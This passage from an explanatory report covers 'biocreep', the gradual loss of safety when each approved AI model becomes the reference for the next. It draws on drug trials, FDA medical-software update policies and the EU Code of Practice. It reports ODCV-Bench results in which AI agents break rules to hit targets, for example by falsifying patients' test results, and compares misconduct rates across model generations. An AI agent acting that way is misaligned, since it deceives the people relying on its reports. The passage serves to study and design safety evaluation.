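A gate can work as intended at every release and still let safety decline over several releases. This can happen when the developer uses a rolling reference, in which each approved model becomes the reference for the next candidate. The resulting decline is called biocreep, or "technocreep" in Schumi and Wittes's term for the same problem in medical devices.

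### How small losses add up

If model B is at most 1 point worse than model A, and model C is at most 1 point worse than B, then C could be 2 points worse than A. A developer who tests C only against B doesn't measure the gap between C and A.

Suppose the first model has a harm rate of 2% and every later model uses up its whole margin:

| Releases after the first model | Harm rate with a 1-point margin | Harm rate with a ratio margin of 1.25 |
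|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 7% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 12% | 18.6% |

The ratio margin permits a smaller increase at first, because a quarter of 2% is half a percentage point. But the permitted increase grows with the harm rate, and from the seventh release the ratio margin is more lenient. A developer who requires candidates to meet both limits would still reach a harm rate of 5.9% after five releases.

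Faults in the evaluation make each step larger. With the imperfect judge from the previous section, a margin of 1 point in measured harm allowed actual harm to rise by 1.47 points. Five releases that each used the full margin would raise the actual harm rate from 2% to about 9.4%, while the measured rate would rise by only 5 points.

### How likely a long decline is

These figures are worst cases. A candidate exactly at the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that five in a row all pass is about 1 in 100 million. Smaller losses are much more likely to get through. The next table assumes a reference model with a harm rate of 2%, a 1-point margin and about 4,100 separate prompts per model, which gives an equally safe candidate a 90% chance of passing:

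| Candidate's true worsening, in points | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts | Average increase in harm with three attempts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 96% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 70% | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 11% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 7% | 0.07 |

The last column shows the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the candidate passes. Candidates about half a point worse cause the largest expected loss, because much worse candidates usually fail and slightly worse ones lose little when they pass.

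If every candidate is half a percentage point worse than the current reference and gets one attempt at the test, the harm rate rises from 2% to about 2.8% on average over five release cycles. With three attempts per cycle, it rises to about 3.5%. Both figures are far below 7%, but the second is a 75% increase in the harm rate, even though every released model passed the test.

A larger test does not prevent this. With 20,000 prompts per model, a candidate that is half a point worse passes about 92% of the time instead of 33%. A larger test is better at blocking candidates whose loss exceeds the margin, but this candidate's loss is within the margin the developer has chosen to tolerate. To slow the decline, the developer has to reduce the margin or limit the total loss across releases.

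### Retries, lucky results and reused tests

Three attempts at the same release raise the chance of passing a half-point loss from 33% to 70%. If a developer keeps testing until the candidate passes, only good luck affects the outcome, though each retry might seem reasonable because a failed test can be bad luck. The protocol by Zhang and colleagues described earlier rules out such unplanned retries.

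Testing several candidates and releasing whichever scores best has the same effect. If ten candidates are all half a point worse than the reference and their results are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes. The best scorer then becomes the next reference, although it is no safer than the other nine.

Reusing the test prompts can hide the decline altogether. Suppose the developer adjusts the candidate at each release until it scores half a point better on the suite, with no improvement on other requests. A candidate that is actually a full point worse then appears only half a point worse, and its chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 33%. Rerunning the reference model doesn't correct for this, because the reference benefits only from earlier adjustments.

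Drug trials have a similar problem when patients don't take the treatment assigned to them. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A weaker drug that passes this way can then become the standard for the next trial, which makes it easier for a still weaker one to pass.

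A pooled test can also let one area decline at every release while the overall score stays level or improves. When Cacioli compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 2,000 exam questions, the newer model scored 2.8 points higher overall, but more of the law questions showed a reliable decline than a reliable improvement. The comparison measured accuracy, but harmful outputs could follow the same pattern.

### Candidates that improve on average

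The gate limits how much worse an approved model is likely to be than its reference, but whether the harm rate rises or falls over a chain of releases depends mainly on the candidates. Suppose half the candidates have a harm rate 0.5 percentage points below the reference's and half have one 0.5 points above it. With 4,100 prompts per model, the safer candidates pass 99.9% of the time and the more harmful ones 33% of the time. The harm rate then falls by about 0.17 points per attempt on average.

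In this example, the harm rate tends to rise only if more than three quarters of the candidates are worse than the reference. Giving each candidate three attempts lowers that threshold to about 59%. With one attempt and 20,000 prompts, the threshold is about 52%, because nearly every candidate then passes, whether or not it is worse than the reference.

A developer who makes real progress on safety with most models is therefore at little risk from biocreep. The risk is greater when developers aim mainly for capability and let safety decline as far as the margin allows. It also grows as the reference model becomes very safe, because the next candidate has less room to improve but just as much room to get worse.

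### Simulated chains of drug trials

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten each compared a new drug with an approved one. Patients on placebo had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. A new drug passed if the synthesis method showed that it kept at least half of the approved drug's effect.

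The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions. They counted the chains that approved an ineffective drug (defined as a ratio of 1.10 or less against placebo) or a harmful one (a ratio below 1).

Chains rarely approved an ineffective drug when each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. The highest rate was 6.0% of chains, in a setting where new drugs were on average much weaker than the first, with a ratio of about 1.17. In many settings, no chain approved an ineffective drug.

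In one setting that the paper describes in detail, new drugs had an average effect of about 1.36, somewhat weaker than the first drug's. The standard drug's effect fluctuated over the chain instead of falling steadily, and the median after 11 trials was still 1.50. But in the worst 5% of chains it had fallen to 1.29 or lower, a loss of more than a third of the original effect on a logarithmic scale. Most of these chains would not count as failures under the paper's definition, because a drug at 1.29 still clearly beats a placebo, though a comparable loss of safety would matter a great deal to a model developer.

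Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated the risk of approving treatments that keep less than a chosen proportion of an effect. This standard is stricter than requiring a treatment to beat a placebo, and it suits a release gate better.

Biocreep was much more common in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations when the constancy assumption failed. In one version, the drugs worked only in some patients, and the proportion of such patients in the trials fell steadily from 95% to 45%. This could happen if patients who already have an effective drug stop volunteering for research. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of chains, and a harmful one in up to 4.9%. Larger trials gave less protection than when the assumption held. Even with five times as many events per trial, an ineffective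 drug was approved in up to 10.2% of chains.

A test suite can lose its usefulness in much the same way if more of its prompts leak with each release, or if newer models recognise more of them as tests. The developer would then see smaller and smaller differences even if the models were becoming less safe at a steady rate.

In chains that later approved an ineffective drug, the first trial had often overestimated the first drug's effect. In the setting described above, but with the falling proportion of responsive patients, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in these chains and about 1.74 in the others. Like an overestimated M1, this allows later drugs to lose more of the effect and still pass. A margin stated directly in percentage points of harm avoids this problem.

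In most of the paper's simulations, the comparator was the approved drug with the highest estimated effect, so a weaker new drug did not automatically become the next comparator. Biocreep would probably be more common among AI releases tested against a rolling reference, where each new release becomes the next comparator even if it is weaker.

Most of the simulations also drew new drugs from the same range, however good the current standard was. AI developers often build a new model from the previous one or with similar methods, so a loss of safety in one model may carry over to the next. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson centred the new drugs slightly below the current standard, the share of chains in which an ineffective drug was approved rose from zero to 23% in one setting. Where new drugs varied widely in quality, the same change reduced that share, presumably because a few excellent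 drugs raised the standard for those that followed.

### Surveys of real trials

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials from trial registers and four leading medical journals. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 trials with the same size and margin but different true effects to estimate the probability that a treatment that passes is worse than the old one by any amount.

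The probability that a treatment is worse than the reference despite passing a non-inferiority trial depends on how many new treatments are worse to begin with. If 69% are worse, the median probability across the trials is 56%, and it exceeds 50% in 64% of them. If half are worse, passing the trial reduces the proportion to 36% on average. Margins tended to be stricter in trials whose main outcome was death, and the median probability was 41% in those trials, compared with 58% in the others.

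Gladstone and Vach add a third limit, M3, to M1 and M2. It is the widest margin at which a treatment that passes is more likely to be better than worse, assuming that 69% of new treatments are worse. A model developer could set a similar limit from its record of past candidates. In the earlier example with 4,100 prompts, if 69% of candidates were half a point worse than the reference and the rest half a point better, about 43% of those that passed would be worse. With 20,000 prompts, about 67% of those that passed would be worse, so the 1-point margin would be wider than this limit allows.

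The 69% is an assumption, and surveys of actual results are more reassuring. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) found final results for 63 of the 74 completed non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007. The new treatments did better than the old ones on average, and the researchers concluded that a general decline was not imminent. Gladstone and Vach also cite two surveys, one of them their own, that found an average difference close to zero.

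This is good evidence against a general decline across medicine, but these surveys do not follow a line of treatments from one comparator to the next. An average across many diseases could also hide a decline in one of them. The article *A victim of its own progress* describes the risk as real in migraine prevention because several approved drugs in the same class have similar but not identical effects.

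### Medical devices

The FDA clears many medical devices through a procedure called 510(k), which resembles a model release more than a drug trial does. The manufacturer has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so the procedure allows long chains of comparisons. Manufacturers often don't need to run a clinical trial, and there is no general statistical margin, so it is hard to say how much decline each comparison allows.

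Some devices do go through non-inferiority trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, covers trials comparing coronary stents (tubes that hold an artery open) and heart valves from different manufacturers. Many of these trials had ratio margins above 1.5, even though the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss. The reviewers warn of biocreep if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. If five successive generations each increased the rate of bad outcomes by the full margin of 1.5, the final rate would be about 7.6 times the original.

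### Whether successive language models get less safe

The best available comparison of model generations covers AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify the test results of the 25 who don't.

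Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only describes why the target matters. Four language models score each run from 0 to 5, though in the main results for current models, none scores its own runs. A median score of 3 or more counts as intentional misconduct.

The researchers ran newer and older models from nine product families on the same scenarios. The misconduct rate was lower for the newer model in five families and higher in four:

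| Models compared | Misconduct, older model | Misconduct, newer model | Change, in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
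| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are statistically significant. None of the five decreases is significant, although the average severity of misconduct fell significantly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The mean change across the nine families is an increase of 1.3 points and the median is a decrease of 1.3 points, so the results show no general trend. But they show that a newer model can be much worse than its predecessor, and Li and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to check for such regressions.

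Based on these intervals, only Claude Opus, MiniMax and Gemini would pass the gate, even with a margin of 5 points. The Claude result is less certain than its interval suggests, because the method underestimates uncertainty when a model has no failures. After no failures in 40 scenarios, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios with a failure is about 8.8%.

A less strict rule could still change the average a lot. If the developers of Grok and GPT had held back the two models that were significantly worse, the other seven would have averaged a decrease of about 3.7 points. The measured changes are noisy, but the example shows how blocking a few large regressions could keep a series of models from getting worse overall.

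These results provide little evidence about biocreep. Li and colleagues compared only two models in each family, so they could not see whether small losses accumulated over several releases. Some pairs also skip a version. The comparison of GLM-4.6 with GLM-5.1, for example, leaves out GLM-5. The two clear regressions are sudden jumps of 15 and 23 points, whereas biocreep consists of losses that are each small enough to pass a test. No developer is known to have used a non-inferiority gate for any of these releases, so even a steady decline would not have shown that such gates allow one.

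The benchmark also covers only 40 scenarios, all synthetic. Every run used the same software scaffold at temperature zero, and no human checked the judges' scores. To measure biocreep, researchers would need to run at least four or five successive models from one family on the same fresh prompts, with enough prompts to detect changes of about a point.

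## Which earlier model to compare against

With a rolling reference, small losses can add up because no test compares the newest model with the oldest. A developer could instead compare each candidate with a fixed anchor, with the safest model so far, or with every earlier release. The table assumes a margin of 1 percentage point and a first model with a harm rate of 2%. The last column also assumes that the developer has since released a model at 0.5% and then one at 0.9%.

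| Comparator | Highest harm rate after ten releases that each stay within the margin | Limit for the next candidate after models at 2.0%, 0.5% and 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | 12% | 1.9% |
| Fixed anchor (the first model) | 3% | 3.0% |
| Safest model so far | 3% | 1.5% |
| Every earlier release | 3% | 1.5% |

### A fixed anchor

A fixed anchor limits the total loss to one margin, however many models the developer releases. But it doesn't protect later improvements. In the last column, the harm rate has fallen to 0.9%, yet the next model could have more than three times that rate and stay within the limit.

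The anchor can also block an improvement, leaving users with the more harmful model. Suppose a series of small losses has brought the current model to 2.9%, and the developer has a candidate at 2.7%. With 4,100 separate prompts per model, the candidate has only about a 14% chance of passing, because it is 0.7 points worse than the anchor.

Anchors also become obsolete. Once a developer withdraws an old model, outside evaluators can no longer run it. Even while it is still available, new jailbreaks might raise its harm rate from 2% to 10%, which would raise the candidate's limit to 11%. On other tasks, an old model can make the gate very strict. If it can't write working attack code, its harm rate on requests for such code will be close to zero whether or not it refuses them, and a more capable candidate will fail unless it refuses nearly all of them. That may be the right result for a severe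 harm, but the limit is strict because the anchor lacks ability, not because of its safety training.

The anchor model should itself be acceptably safe, because an unsafe one makes every later limit too lenient. The EU's code of practice sets its own conditions for a "safe reference model".

### The safest model so far

Comparing each candidate with the safest earlier model preserves safety gains and limits losses, but it can also block many useful releases. If one model reached 0.5% by refusing a lot of harmless requests, a later model at 1.6% would be over the limit even if it was more helpful and safer than most of its predecessors. A developer might then hesitate to release an unusually safe model because it would make every later release harder.

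The earlier model with the lowest measured harm rate may have scored lowest by chance. Suppose ten earlier models all have a true harm rate of 2%, and the developer tested each on 4,000 prompts. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.66% on average. If the gate uses that stored score, an equally safe candidate has about a 60% chance of passing with a 1-percentage-point margin, compared with about 90% if the reference model had not been chosen for its low score.

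To avoid this problem, the developer can use old scores only to choose the comparator, then run that model again on new prompts. The comparison is then fair, although the chosen model may still not be the safest.

When the gate covers several harms, there may be no single safest model. One earlier model might be safest on cyberattacks and another on self-harm. A candidate that has to match the best record on each harm would then face a standard that no released model has met.

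### Every earlier release

If a candidate has to be non-inferior to every earlier release, the developer doesn't need to know which release is safest. The error rate for each comparison can stay at 2.5%, as it can when testing for several harms.

Comparing against more earlier models again lowers a safe candidate's chance of passing. With 2,100 shared prompts and a 2% disagreement rate between any two models, an equally safe candidate has a 90% chance of passing against one earlier model, 71% against five and 60% against ten. Restoring the 90% chance with ten earlier models takes about 3,400 prompts. The developer would also have to run and judge about 37,000 answers, compared with 4,200 for one earlier model, and keep every old model available.

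### Updates to medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) compares several of these rules. It deals with diagnostic software such as ContaCT, which checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist. By 2019, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. That year, it proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates under a protocol it had approved in advance, but it gave no specific design for one.

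Feng and colleagues assume that a manufacturer can propose any update, good or bad, and can learn from earlier decisions. An update may replace an existing version if it meets two conditions, where higher scores are better:

- On every outcome, new score ≥ old score − margin.
- On at least one outcome, new score > old score.

For diagnostic software, the usual outcomes are sensitivity and specificity. For a language model, they could be safety on each harm and helpfulness.

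Two acceptable updates in a row can produce software that is worse than the original on every outcome. Suppose the margin is 5 points and version A has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Version B, with 84% sensitivity and 76% specificity, is an acceptable replacement for A. Version C, with 79% sensitivity and 77% specificity, is an acceptable replacement for B, but it is worse than A on both outcomes.

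The paper compares four ways of applying the rule:

- **Reset** tests each update against the version approved most recently, with a 5% error rate.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original version, also with a 5% error rate.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) tests each update against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons as BAC but tolerates more bad approvals when the software has recently improved.

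Reset is a rolling reference and Baseline a fixed anchor. BAC and BABR use every earlier release.

### How BAC and BABR limit errors over time

BAC counts an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. A slow decline therefore counts as an error even if each update was acceptable compared with the one before. The procedure for each update is:

1. Give the update a deadline and a small share of an overall error budget.
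2. Collect new patient data after the manufacturer has proposed the update, so that the manufacturer can't have trained it on the test data.
3. Compare the update with the oldest approved version. If it passes, compare it with the next oldest, and stop at the first failure.
4. Approve the update if it passes every comparison, including those with any versions approved while it was waiting. Otherwise, repeat the comparisons with more data until the deadline.

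The update has to pass the comparisons in order, so making several of them requires no correction. The policy does correct for checking the data repeatedly, by spreading the update's share of the error budget over the checks.

In the simulations, BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each update gets a share of this budget, and the shares in a window can't add up to more than 0.2. If the manufacturer proposes one update at each time point and the policy divides the budget evenly, each update gets about 1.3%, much less than the 5% that Reset and Baseline allow. When an update's tests drop out of the window, its share returns to the budget.

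With an unlimited window, the shares never return, so later updates face increasingly strict tests until almost nothing can pass. With a window of 15, later updates still have a chance of passing, but the guarantee is weaker and would allow about two bad approvals on average over 150 time points.

BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window. A benchmark is an approved version that tests have shown to be superior to the previous benchmark. With a limit of 0.2, the policy tolerates an expected 0.2 bad approvals if there are no new benchmarks, 0.4 if there is one and 0.6 if there are two. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

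BABR makes sense if occasional drops in performance are tolerable as long as the software improves on average. It is a poor fit for severe harms, because a developer that has made good releases could then be allowed a larger number of dangerous ones.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated software with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity, and ran each simulation 50 times. The preprint (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tabulates the results.

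The declining simulation lasted 200 time points. Each proposed update was 0.025 worse than the current version on one outcome and 0.0125 better on the other, and the outcome that got worse alternated. The periodic simulation lasted 100 time points. Its proposed updates improved for the first 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten and improving for ten.

| Policy | Declining: final sensitivity | Declining: updates approved | Periodic: final sensitivity | Periodic: average sensitivity | Periodic: updates approved |
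|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 8.9 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 2.7 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 1.2 | 0.749 | 0.766 | 42.4 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 1.0 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 1.9 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.9 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 1.9 |

In the declining simulation, sensitivity under Reset fell by 0.073, about one and a half times the margin, and specificity fell by almost as much. Baseline did as well as BAC because the original version was also the best one, so comparing against a fixed reference was enough.

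In the periodic simulation, the original version soon became too weak a comparator. Baseline approved about 42 updates, many worse than the version they replaced, because even a much worse update could beat the original. Reset did slightly better than BAC, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Reset's higher error rate for each test.

Reset probably avoided a decline in the periodic simulation because sensitivity and specificity rose and fell together. A declining update was better on neither outcome, so it failed the rule's second condition. In the declining simulation, each update was better on one outcome and could pass. AI releases are more like the declining simulation, because a new model is nearly always better at something. If any gain in helpfulness satisfies the second condition, it won't stop a slow decline in safety.

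### The cost in blocked improvements

When the proposed updates were mostly good, the stricter policies delayed improvement. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining the same model on more data. After 40 time points, every policy that allowed updates had reached a sensitivity of about 0.95. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.922 under the policy that approved every update, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under BAC. BAC could catch up because improvements too small to detect individually eventually added up to one large enough to detect.

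In another simulation, each proposed update was 4% better than the current version on both outcomes. The preprint's text gives an average difference of 4% between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but in its table both end at 0.802. The journal version repeats the 4% figure.

The table's figures for the final versions seem more plausible. Even the policy that approved every update ended at only 0.803 after 18 updates, which suggests that performance in the simulation had a ceiling. In that case, BABR's main drawback was delay, with an average sensitivity of 0.757 compared with 0.771 under Reset. If the 4% figure is right, BABR also left users with a noticeably worse product.

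Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of useful improvement. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automated policy handling the updates in between. They also study only software whose predictions don't affect the patient's outcome, whereas a deployed language model affects its users, who may change what they ask once they know what it will answer.

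### When the population changes

BAC's guarantee assumes that patients stay much the same over time. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. BAC still controlled the error rate when performance fluctuated but the same updates remained unacceptable throughout. When the ranking of versions kept changing, bad updates sometimes looked superior at the time of the test. Average sensitivity under BAC was then 0.687, below the 0.712 achieved with no updates.

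Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption of a stable population. The proposed method runs several approval strategies side by side. Some approve almost everything, some use repeated non-inferiority tests, and one never lets the software make a prediction. After each batch of labelled data, the method updates the weight of each strategy:

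New weight ∝ old weight × exp(−learning rate × loss)

Strategies that have done well recently gain influence over which version makes the next predictions. The software can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. If the population changes by no more than a known amount between time points, and the developer sets the learning rate accordingly, the average loss will not exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. This penalty is the comparator, so a poor earlier version can't make the standard more lenient.

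Feng ran simulations with 75 labelled cases at each of 50 time points. Repeated tests did well in a stable population but poorly when the population shifted every time a test approved an update. The version of the new method that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in all four settings.

The guarantee was fairly loose, though. Feng set the penalty for abstaining equal to the original model's loss and the margin at 60% of that loss, which allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the original model's.

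Feng also tried the method on real data. In one experiment, a model predicted deaths among more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston between 2009 and 2019. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Both the new method and repeated tests kept the average loss at about 0.08, and approving every update reduced it to 0.075. In another experiment, a model predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. Without updates, its loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15 over ten years. Repeated tests did best, and the new method did almost as well.

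A developer could borrow the idea of weighting strategies by their record, but the method would be hard to use as a release gate. It needs timely, accurate labels from real use, but harmful outputs are rare and often hard to label. Its guarantee also covers only the average loss, so it could still hold if one release among many good ones were very harmful.

### Reusing the same test data

BAC and BABR need new data for every update. Hospitals produce patient data in the course of care, but an AI developer has to pay for new prompts. Feng and colleagues point to methods from machine-learning competitions, where organisers rank many entries on the same data. These methods draw on differential privacy, a way of limiting how much anyone can learn about individual records from published results. The competition methods can't evaluate updates that need patient measurements missing from the old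 data. This matters less for language models, because new models can usually answer old prompts.

A simpler approach is to keep the prompts secret and tell the development team only whether each candidate passed. The results can then influence later candidates in only a limited number of ways. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates (one if the first passed, another if it failed), four possible third candidates, and so on, for a total of 31 over five tests. Dividing the 2.5% error rate by 31 gives about 0.08% per test, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass at or below 2.5%.

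With a 1-point margin and 2% discordant pairs, this stricter test needs about 3,900 prompts, which the developer can use for all five releases. Five separate tests with 2,100 new prompts each would need 10,500, and the chance of at least one false pass could reach about 12%. But because the prompts are secret, the team can't look at the failures to find out what went wrong. The developer would need separate prompts for that, and would still have to replace the secret ones as new jailbreaks appeared.

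FDA scientists continue to work on these questions with Feng and Romain Pirracchio of the University of California, San Francisco. Their project, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, began in December 2020.

### Predetermined change control plans

FDA's 2019 proposal has since developed into predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market a device, and can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. IMDRF (2026), a document from an international forum of device regulators, describes similar plans with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.

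The comparator in the impact assessment is the original device. StarFish Medical, which designs medical devices, lists a comparison of the modified model with the original in its summary of the requirements. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says the manufacturer should compare the device after each individual change with the unmodified version and discuss the cumulative impact of all the changes. The cumulative impact matters because changes that are each acceptable alone could still do too much damage together.

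The law also prevents one kind of chain. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* lets FDA clear a plan for a device if, among other conditions, the device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A later device may use as its own predicate only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. This rule, which Congress added in December 2022, keeps the reference version fixed for as long as the plan lasts. It doesn't prevent the longer chains that form when manufacturers obtain a separate clearance for each new device.

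China uses the last registered version as the comparator, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If a manufacturer retrains a device on new data and its performance differs significantly from the last registered version's, the change is major and needs a new review. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle it internally. Because the comparator stays the same until the next registration, performance can't drift without limit through a series of small updates. But as with a regression check, a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference, which makes a review easier to avoid.

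### A design with a fixed anchor and a cumulative allowance

An AI developer could combine a rolling reference, which protects recent gains, with a fixed anchor, which limits the total loss. Suppose model A has a harm rate of 2% and the developer decides that no later model may exceed 3%. The cumulative allowance is then 1 percentage point for all future releases together. Each candidate must pass two safety tests before the developer considers its helpfulness:

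- **Against the last release:** a margin of 0.5 points and an error rate of 2.5%.
- **Against model A:** a margin of 1 point and an error rate of 0.5%.

The error rate for the comparison with model A is lower because the developer splits a fixed error budget across several tests, as BAC does. With five tests at 0.5% each, the chance of releasing any model that exceeds the allowance is at most 2.5%. Failed tests count towards the five. After the fifth test, people outside the release team review the whole series before the developer gets a new error budget.

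For each decision, the candidate, the last release and model A all answer the same 8,400 new prompts. If any two models disagree on 2% of prompts, the upper end of the interval is about 0.30 points above the measured difference from the last release and about 0.40 points above the measured difference from model A. A series of five candidates might look like this, with all figures in percentage points:

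| Candidate | Change from last release | Upper end (limit 0.5) | Change from model A | Upper end (limit 1.0) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.15 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.55 | Pass |
| C | +0.18 | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.73 | Pass |
| D | +0.17 | 0.47 | +0.50 | 0.90 | Pass |
| E | +0.15 | 0.45 | +0.65 | 1.05 | Fail |
| F | −0.20 | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.70 | Pass |

Candidate E is no worse relative to the last release, D, than B was relative to its own predecessor, so E would have passed a test that used only a rolling reference. It fails the comparison with model A because earlier releases had already used up most of the allowed loss in safety. Model D stays in service until the developer produces F, which is safer than D.

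Running a third model increases the number of answers by half. The comparison can also become less precise as model A gets older, because A will probably disagree with new models more often. If the disagreement rate rises to 3%, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 0.49 points above the measured difference from A, and candidate D would narrowly pass.

The developer can tighten the limit when safety improves. Suppose a later model, G, has a harm rate of 1.2%, and a second test on new prompts confirms that it is safer than model A. Making G the anchor lowers the limit from 3% to 2.2%. The second test guards against choosing a model that scored well by chance.

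If the developer has to retire model A before a safer model can replace it, the new anchor should get only what is left of the allowance. Suppose D is in service then, and a comparison of A and D on a larger set of 40,000 prompts finds that D is 0.50 points worse, with the upper end of the confidence interval at 0.64. D can then become the anchor with an allowance of 0.36 points, which is the original 1 point minus 0.64. A new allowance of 1 point would let later models get up to a full point worse than D, whose harm rate is already 2.5%.

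## Relative safety comparisons in the EU code and in developers' releases

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a rule that resembles a non-inferiority gate. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

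That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers the most advanced models and large-scale dangers called systemic risks. Developers must assess at least these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Appendix 2, a developer can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

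### Which models can be the reference

An earlier model can serve as the safe reference model for a given risk if:

- the developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, or else the model was on the market before the Code came out;
- the developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards; and
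- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them as reference models. Another company's model can also qualify if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment of it, including its parameters.

Apart from the exception for older models, the Code therefore requires the reference model to be acceptable in its own right. The developer sets the standard for this by defining measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explaining how it will use them. The standard is fixed, although the developer writes it. An ordinary non-inferiority gate doesn't require the reference model to pass an absolute test of this kind.

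### What the candidate has to show

The candidate counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets all of these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the candidate could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the candidate's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those relevant to the risk.
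- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially greater.

The score comparison has the same form as a non-inferiority test, with a reference model, a limit in one direction and a small tolerance. The condition about known differences is closer to a regression check. Weak testing could make this condition easier to meet, because a developer who has never compared how often the two models deceive users doesn't know of any difference.

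The developer must also justify its use of the clause in the report to the AI Office, and must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information. These duties put much of the burden of proof back on the developer.

### A margin without a number

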